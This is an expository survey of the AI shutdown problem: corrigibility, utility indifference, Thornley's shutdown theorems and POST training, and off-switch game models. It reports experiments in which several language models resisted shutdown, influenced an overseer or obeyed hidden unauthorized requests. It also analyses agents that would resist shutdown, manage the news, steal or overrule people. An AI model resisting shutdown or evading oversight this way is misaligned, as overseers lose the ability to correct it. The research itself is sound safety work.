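von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general version for two-player games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy that may be mixed, and the other best-responds. Taken as a set, the leader's possible payoffs are at least as high as those in the Nash equilibria of the original game. They are also at least as high as those in its correlated equilibria, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and both do best to comply. Part of the reason is simple: the leader can always commit to their own half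 of a Nash equilibrium, and the other player's half is still a best response. The comparison is between sets because the follower may have several best responses that are worth different amounts to the leader.

In the game with up, down, left and right, Ann can earn more by committing to a random mix of moves than by committing to a single move. In the only Nash equilibrium, she plays down and earns 2. If she commits to up, Bob plays right and she earns 3. If she commits to playing up with probability *p*, Bob expects *p* from right and 1 − *p* from left, so he plays right whenever *p* is above 1/2. Ann then earns 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p*, so she can get as close to 3.5 as she likes by choosing *p* just above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 Bob is indifferent, and she earns 3.5 only if he chooses right.

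Being read hurts a player when the opponent can see more than the probabilities of her moves. If Bob could see the result of Ann's coin toss before choosing, he would play left whenever it came out as down, and her average payoff would fall from 3.5 to 2.5.

Being read can also hurt a player who didn't expect it when choosing a strategy. In Ismail's centipede game, the machine that stops only at its last move beats a person who always continues but loses to one who knows its plan. In Chicken, a person who knows that the machine will swerve whenever it sees them going straight has reason to go straight. Although the person can read the machine's rule for responding, the person is the one who commits.

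People who can read a machine's strategy can find their best response to it, but that response may be to give way. If the strategy would make any attempt to correct the machine very damaging, a rational person who read it might decide not to try.

### Programs that read each other

When two players can read each other, they need not end up endlessly trying to outguess each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each person submits a program to play for them, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. In one example, two programmers decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each is better off if both share than if neither does, but best off if only the other shares, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

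Suppose both programmers submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2 in the version of the dilemma above. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ, the original program defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they play only once and defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed action.

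The program compares texts and never runs its opponent, so the regress does not arise. The programmers cannot keep outguessing each other either, because they choose at the same moment and cannot revise a program after seeing the other's. In effect, each commits to a rule that depends on the other's. A person who reads a machine's code but remains free to do anything afterwards has made no such commitment, so the machine would have no assurance of being rewarded for cooperating.

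Tennenholtz extends the idea to any finite game with any number of players. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, even when that player best-responds. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point can be played in a program equilibrium. All the players submit the same program, which plays its owner's part in the combination if all the submitted texts match. If one player submits something different, the others' programs switch to strategies that hold that player to the threat point, so nobody gains by deviating.

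The result makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither programmer can gain by changing only their own program. In Chicken, each player's threat point is 1, so the theorem allows both to swerve, but it also allows the machine to go straight while the person swerves. Reading code enlarges the range of stable outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs.

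Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a single space will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that try to prove how the other will behave. These programs can cooperate without having the same code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

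Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. With a small probability, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against itself and copies what the opponent does. The small probability of immediate cooperation eventually ends the chain of nested simulations. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs of this kind cannot achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share random numbers.

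## Can a useful agent be indifferent to being switched off?

A person who can read a machine's strategy still needs a way to stop the machine. The obvious tool is a shutdown button, but an agent that pursues a goal usually has a stake in whether anyone presses it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked what kind of agent would leave people free to correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarizes their four requirements:

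- The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

One way to meet the first requirement is to make the agent indifferent to the button. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function, which gives its payoff from each outcome. The term varies so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, the term adds 6 to shutting down. If it comes to expect 15 from carrying on, the term rises to 11. A fixed bonus would not work, because the agent would resist shutdown whenever carrying on was worth more than shutting down plus the bonus,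 and seek shutdown whenever it was worth less.

Such an agent is also indifferent to whether the button works, so it would use no resources to repair a broken one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes these agents as behaving as if they were certain never to shut down. They make long-term investments even when they will very probably shut down before seeing a return, and, as Soares and colleagues had pointed out, they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues also found that indifferent agents may "manage the news", for example by arranging in advance to shut down if they receive bad news. Armstrong's proposal specifies a utility function but not a method for training an agent to have it.

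### Three actions and a button

The difficulty extends beyond Armstrong's method. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's three theorems show how hard this combination is to achieve.

The first theorem concerns an agent with three available actions. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone will press it with probability *g*. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it carries on. The three actions affect only these probabilities. The theorem has six premises:

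1. **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
2. **Transitivity:** the agent's preferences are transitive, as Arrow required of a social ranking.
3. **Better Chances**, which Thorstad calls monotonicity: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a lower one.
4. **Backward Induction:** the agent judges its present actions by what it predicts it would choose or get at the next step.
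5. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in which of the three actions it took.
6. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between outcomes that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.

According to the theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome where its shutdown button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome where the button is pressed will reliably try to cause it.

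For example, suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it expects to discover 10 if it carries on and 4 if it shuts down. The probability that the button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the press and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. Trying to prevent the press then gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 facts on average, leaving the button alone gives 7, and trying to cause the press gives 4.6. If the agent instead expected 4 facts from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, trying to cause the press would give the highest average.

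The proof doesn't need numerical values. The three actions' unpressed outcomes differ only in which action came before, so by the fifth and sixth premises the agent is indifferent between them. The same is true of the pressed outcomes. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers carrying on after one action prefers it after all three. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each action as a lottery, with a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of carrying on. By Better Chances, it prefers the lottery with the 90 percent chance, and by Option Set Independence, this preference holds when all three actions are available.

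### Discrimination and patience

An agent with no preference about the button would escape the first theorem. The second theorem shows that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent. (Arrow's Social Ordering condition requires the same of a group's preferences.) This is because a complete and transitive agent that is indifferent between X and Y ranks everything better than X above Y, and everything worse than X below Y.

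Suppose an agent can have a short life or a long one, discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long one with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to the same long one. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. The more finely an agent discriminates between better and worse results, which is part of being useful, the more often it has a preference about whether the off button is pressed.

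Interfering with a button takes time and energy, so an agent might have a preference about the button and still leave it alone. The third theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to influence the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and that two lives are equally good if they have the same utilities at every step and the same moment of shutdown.

Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes only modest patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether shutdown comes immediately or after an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Then 50 facts followed by an empty step are as good to it as 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown. It prefers 101 facts at the second step to either, so it would give up the 50 facts to prevent shutdown and discover 101 later.

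The general proof starts from a point at which a patient agent would accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, and would refuse a small gain now that brought a larger loss later. By Completeness, the agent either prefers carrying on to shutting down, prefers shutting down, or is indifferent. If it prefers carrying on, it also prefers taking the early loss and getting the later gain to shutting down without the loss. If it prefers shutting down, it would forgo the early gain in order to shut down, rather than take the gain and carry on with the later loss. If it is indifferent, it has both of these preferences. More patient agents would make larger sacrifices, so there is a trade-off between patience, which makes an agent useful, and its willingness to leave the button alone.

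### Looking for a premise to drop

Adding the premise that the agent always leaves the button alone turns these results into impossibility theorems. Thornley looks for a premise that a useful agent could violate and whose violation would keep the agent from interfering with the button. In 2024, no premise clearly met both conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. A useful agent might be able to violate Transitivity, but it is hard to see how that would keep it from interfering. Armstrong's agents violate Option Set Independence and have the drawbacks already described. Impatient agents would interfere less, but they would also be less useful.

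Dropping Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation looks more natural, since developers could train agents to dislike interfering. In the example with 10 and 4 facts, an aversion worth 6 facts lowers the value of preventing a press from 9.4 to 3.4, below the 7 from leaving the button alone. But the aversion might be too weak. If the agent could discover ten times as many facts in either case, preventing a press would be worth 94 − 6 = 88, and leaving the button alone would be worth 70. The aversion might also be too narrow, because an agent that has learned to avoid the kinds of interference its developers thought of may not avoid others. Nobody could yet check whether an agent had learned to avoid interference in general or only those kinds.

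That leaves Completeness, which became the basis of Thornley's own proposal.

### Having no preference without being indifferent

Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the mint is improved with chocolate chips. If they had been indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer the improved mint to pistachio. Decision theorists call a lack of preference that persists after some improvement a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

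Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, a proposal called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). "Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. In the example with 36 pairs, the agent would still prefer more facts to fewer within each length, but all 36 pairs of a short and a long life would be gaps. No improvement to either life, however large, would create a preference. The proposal therefore tries to ensure that the agent has no wishes about the button, rather than giving people a button that works against its wishes.

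Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between lives of different lengths without resisting shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never regards any length as impossible. All its actions are therefore lotteries over the same possible lengths, and an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel.

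Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip but is much more likely to keep running for longer.

| Action | If its life lasts one step | If its life lasts two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

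An agent that maximized the average would resist shutdown. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. A neutral agent compares the actions within each column. Allowing shutdown is better in both columns, so the agent allows it, even though nobody intended it to care about paperclips.

The argument requires resisting shutdown to have some downside for the agent, which Thornley expects in almost every situation. One exception is when the most convenient place for the agent to build a factory happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Such accidents would be much less likely to matter if there were several ways to shut the agent down.

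To be useful, the agent must also choose sensibly when one action is better for a short life and another for a long one. With some further premises, Thornley derives the rule that the agent should add up an action's utilities for each possible length, ignoring how probable each length is, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose the agent may last one step or two. One investment earns $1 at the first step and nothing later, and another earns nothing at first and $3 at the second step. If a dollar counts equally at every length, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent makes the second investment. It behaves roughly as you might if you were certain you could not change your chance of dying at any moment.

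Thornley discusses several problems with dropping Completeness. One is that an agent with incomplete preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. It might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, and that whether philosophers would call this rational does not matter to an engineer.

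Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it stays on. It has a 99 percent chance of staying on if it works honestly and a 1 percent chance if it steals. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because $2 is better than $1 if it is shut down and $102 is better than $101 if it stays on. Thornley points out that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

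The agent can also still manage the news. Suppose it has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. After bad news it will have one more step but earn nothing more. After good news it could earn $3 more at that step, but it will probably shut down first. If it does nothing, the probability of bad news and a long life is 0.5, and the probability of good news and a long life is 0.1, so its average earnings in a long life are (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50. If it arranges in advance for another machine to resist shutdown after good news, the second probability rises to 0.4 and the average to about $3.33. A short life earns $2 either way, so the agent makes the arrangement. Thornley expects this to be rare, because the agent must be able to bind itself or another machine in advance, and doing so uses resources. If it waits for the news, it no longer has any reason to spend resources on resisting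 shutdown.

### Training agents to choose at random

The training method has the agent play the same small game repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices, and reduces its reward for repeating a length of life. If the agent collects a coin of value *c* in round *i*, its reward is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one twice. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short life and about 1.11 for a long one. Alternating would earn more reward, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by *m* keeps a long life from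 earning extra reward just because it offers more coins.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), using simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board of squares. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 with new designs. The agents collected coins before shutdown and could delay it by stepping on a particular square. The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 others.

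Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length of life it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new method | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new method |
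|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent (PPO) | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| Gridworld agent (A2C) | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The agents learned to randomize without becoming less useful by this measure. The gridworld agents also improved on unfamiliar boards, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept them from overfitting to the training boards.

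A more direct test gave the language model 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer, which reduced oversight but raised its expected reward. The alternative kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for each length of life. The ordinarily trained model influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time, and the model trained with the new method did so 47 percent of the time. This is a large reduction, but a neutral agent should never have influenced the overseer, and an agent choosing at random would have done so about half the time. The model had learned to choose at random between lengths, but the test gives little sign that it had also learned not to give up reward for a longer life. Thornley argues that an agent with the first habit will also have the second, and Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of this to future work.

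### Putting the shutdown instruction first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also gives up Completeness, but for the person's preferences. In its model, a machine learns what a person wants from their choices, and always leaves the person in charge if they are fully rational. Someone who has to choose between two answers they find incomparable may choose differently on different days, which the machine will mistake for irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say that two answers are incomparable.

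For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues drop a different assumption, the Archimedean property, which implies that no outcome is infinitely better than another. With ordinary numerical utilities, a large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty for evading shutdown, as it did with the aversion worth 6 facts. They instead give the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Once someone has told it to shut down, it ranks complying and discovering nothing above evading and discovering a million facts. If the instruction is to stay on, the machine complies by staying on.

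This addresses the worry that an aversion might be too weak, but the aversion might still be too narrow. The machine must still learn which actions count as evasion, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from preference data. POST is simpler, because the length of an agent's life is easy to observe. Strict priority is also awkward under uncertainty, because a machine that ranks its actions first by their probability of compliance will sacrifice any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in that probability.

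### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but questions what it shows, because in the setting of the first theorem nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something it found in the street to dropping it, but prefer dropping it once its owner asks. An agent may likewise prefer to carry on, but prefer to shut down if someone requests it.

A request could matter in two ways. First, it is evidence. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down 4, and the request persuades the agent that there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −100 if it carries on. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent prefers to shut down. The first theorem still applies, but now it implies that the agent will try to cause the pressing. Thornley counts this as a failure, whereas Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its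 own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. (The off-switch game, in which a machine unsure of what people want may leave the switch to them, rests on a similar idea.)

Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and defying a request. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even if nobody has trained it specifically to leave buttons alone.

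Both points depend on what the agent cares about. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, a disaster for people is no reason to stop, and a request to shut down is a sign that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad likewise says that to restore the worry, its defenders would have to argue that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

Experiments on language models support part of Thorstad's case. As Thorstad reports, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent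 for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 percent. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt rather than the user's prompt, even though the system prompt normally has priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. The resistance also vanished when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. If the models were trying to preserve themselves, we would expect the opposite, so much of the original resistance probably came from conflicting instructions.

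Newer models mostly comply with shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into records of programming and computer tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in real developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on the second set, where Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied.

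Without the signature check, those two rates rose to 47.5 and 23 percent. Some of this was reasonable caution, since a shutdown request may be unauthorized. When the researchers hid unauthorized requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. But doubt about the sender can't explain all the failures, because 61 percent of those in the developers' conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' replies gave unfinished work as the reason.

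### From resistance to catastrophe

People often cite the difficulty of shutdown as a reason to think that AI threatens humanity's survival. Thorstad argues that such a threat would require agents to resist requests to stop even when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, and none of Thornley's theorems or the experiments with maths problems involves such a case. Showing that an agent doesn't always do what people want falls far short of showing that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The familiar argument that staying on helps with almost any goal falls short in the same way, because an agent may have several goals, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them.

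Thorstad raises a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. In their setting, an agent meets a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or move on to other states, including some it can keep returning to. Whenever a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of these returnable states makes shutting down no longer best for a patient enough agent. The share of reward functions that favour shutdown shrinks as the number of returnable states grows.

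The conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown follows only if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations the agent has met. Thorstad finds this implausible because trained models generalize. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake.

### The cost of neutrality

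Thorstad's last objection is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the 4, while a perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 3. If the better coin were worth 1,000, the ordinary agent would get 1,000 and the neutral agent would average 501. The neutral agent would still get the maximum usefulness score, because that score only compares its result with the best one for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

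Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, about paying to protect a car's windshield. Such reasoning is a mistake for someone who would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than not pay and have it smashed. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so by its own preferences it makes no mistake. This defends the agent's consistency, but the people who use it may well prefer that it live longer and collect the better coin.

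The better defence of the agent's performance is that it would choose randomly mainly in training. In the real world, where an agent can't rule out any length of life, Thornley's rule has it pursue its goal as well as it can within each length. It then gives up only what it could gain by influencing when it shuts down, and people who find it useful can leave it running. That loss can still be large, as with the agent that steals $2 and loses its chance of another $100. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the loss by training agents to follow the rule and counting everything they collect, however long they live.

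Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the other safeguards are to fail. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers neither fully align an agent with what people want nor make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments give too little reason to expect a failure complete enough to cause a catastrophe.

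## When will a machine leave the off switch to a person?

A machine that wants what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to let the person decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) for a simple model with one person and one machine. The machine in this model prefers to leave its off switch working, whereas Armstrong's method makes a machine indifferent to the switch.

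### The off-switch game

The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be positive or negative. Switching off is worth 0. The machine moves first and has three choices. It can act without consulting the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the person what it proposes and wait for them to allow the action or press the switch.

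The theorem has three premises:

1. **Shared goal:** the machine maximizes the expected value of the outcome to the person.
2. **Uncertainty:** the machine thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative.
3. **Rational person:** the person allows the action if *U* is at least 0, and presses the switch otherwise.

If the machine waits, the result is *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting would give *U* and switching off would give 0, so waiting is at least as good as either in every case, and therefore on average. This holds even without Uncertainty. With that premise, waiting is strictly better than both on average, because it avoids the bad cases that acting would include and keeps the good cases that switching off would lose.

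Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

This possibility theorem proves that a certain kind of machine would defer to people. Adding a fourth premise, that the machine does better by bypassing the person, would turn it into a no-go theorem, because the four premises could not all hold. As in Arrow's theorem, dropping one of the original premises could then restore consistency, but a machine that satisfied the remaining premises would have a reason to bypass people. Anyone who wants the machine to defer therefore needs the original premises to hold.

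### A person who makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. Acting is worth 2, so the machine stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine thinks the action is probably good, it defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. A machine that is 99 percent sure would defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time.

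A machine with no uncertainty has no reason to wait. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10 × (1 − *e*). Acting is better unless the person never errs, in which case the two are equal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is unreliable, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

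The person's decision must also depend on *U*. If lightning had a 50% chance of tripping the switch, regardless of the action's value, waiting would give 1 in the example, halfway between acting and switching off. A random choice between two options can't be better than the better option.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person whose mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, they misjudge an action worth 10 or −10 about 27 percent of the time, but one worth 50 or −50 less than 1 percent of the time. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

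σ²*r* − |μ|*c*.

Here *r* is the average rate at which the probability of permission rises with *U*, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which moves can reveal hidden information.

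Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this lowers its average payoff. Suppose the person in the example errs 45 percent of the time. A machine with the right probabilities acts and earns 2 on average. A machine that wrongly treats the action as equally likely to be good or bad expects 0 from acting and 0.5 from waiting, so it waits and averages 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from. People who want to keep control might still find the loss acceptable.

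### Listening without obeying

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can make a machine do better by not asking a person. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90 percent sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob does better by not asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2 percent. The threshold is this low because Rob would probably be right to book anyway, and a wrong refusal loses 45 on average compared with 5 for a wrong approval.

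Misleading answers could come from a noisy connection, or from Alice lying to Rob or to herself. Rob may be right not to defer to someone unreliable. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that infers an imperfectly rational person's preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders. But Neth points out that this depends on the machine's initial beliefs about people's preferences. The game was supposed to free designers from having to specify those preferences correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard. In a case Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine is so confident in its plan to stop climate change that it permanently turns the sky orange without asking.

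The proof resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But deferring to someone means obeying their answer as well as learning it, and Good's theorem covers only the learning. If Alice's answers are misleading 2 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. A machine can therefore value what people tell it and still overrule them.

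The machine might also learn the person's preferences from something other than their decision. Suppose the person errs 10 percent of the time, so that waiting is worth 5 in the first example. If the machine could disable its switch and then infer the person's preferences from old messages, with an error rate of 5 percent, it would get 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The theorem also assumes that asking doesn't lower the payoff. If asking lowered it by more than 4 in the first example, the machine would act without asking, even if the person never erred.

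Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet either condition. Designers may want a machine to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such a machine may avoid information because it could be misleading. An extreme version of this machine judges each choice only by its worst possible result. If the person might wrongly allow a bad action, waiting could lead to a payoff of −10, so the machine switches itself off without asking. This is cautious, but the person never gets to decide.

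Revising probabilities exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly. However small that chance is, there are situations in which the machine should refuse free information. Neth sees a dilemma here for anyone who hopes to prove that AI will be beneficial, because the strong premises that support interesting guarantees may not be true of real systems, and weaker premises that cover more systems prove little.

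### A mistake in the machine's goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the premise of a shared goal by supposing that programmers made an error. A machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. Only the person knows which value the risky option has. Ten percent of the time, a sign error makes the machine calculate 54 instead of −50.

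The faulty machine is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Nothing the person says could make the safe option look better, so the machine ignores them. The error coincides with the dangerous case 5 percent of the time, so even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine values shutting down at 0 and ignores that command too.

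The result improves if programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command. The person can then order the safe option and, if the machine starts on the risky one anyway, shut it down. This yields 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the advantage is lost if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Compensating the machine for shutdown, as Armstrong proposed, works in Carey's example if avoiding those situations leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the machine slightly better off, perhaps because the machine can reuse the button's parts.

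A shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that people have verified. In the off-switch game, however, whether the machine defers depends on it having a correct account of everything that might matter to the person.

### When each side knows something different

The person in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared goal and a rational person. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

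| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they refuse, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree, and the average over both versions is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait when the code is modern. Legacy code then earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and modern code earns (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, for an average of 1.75.

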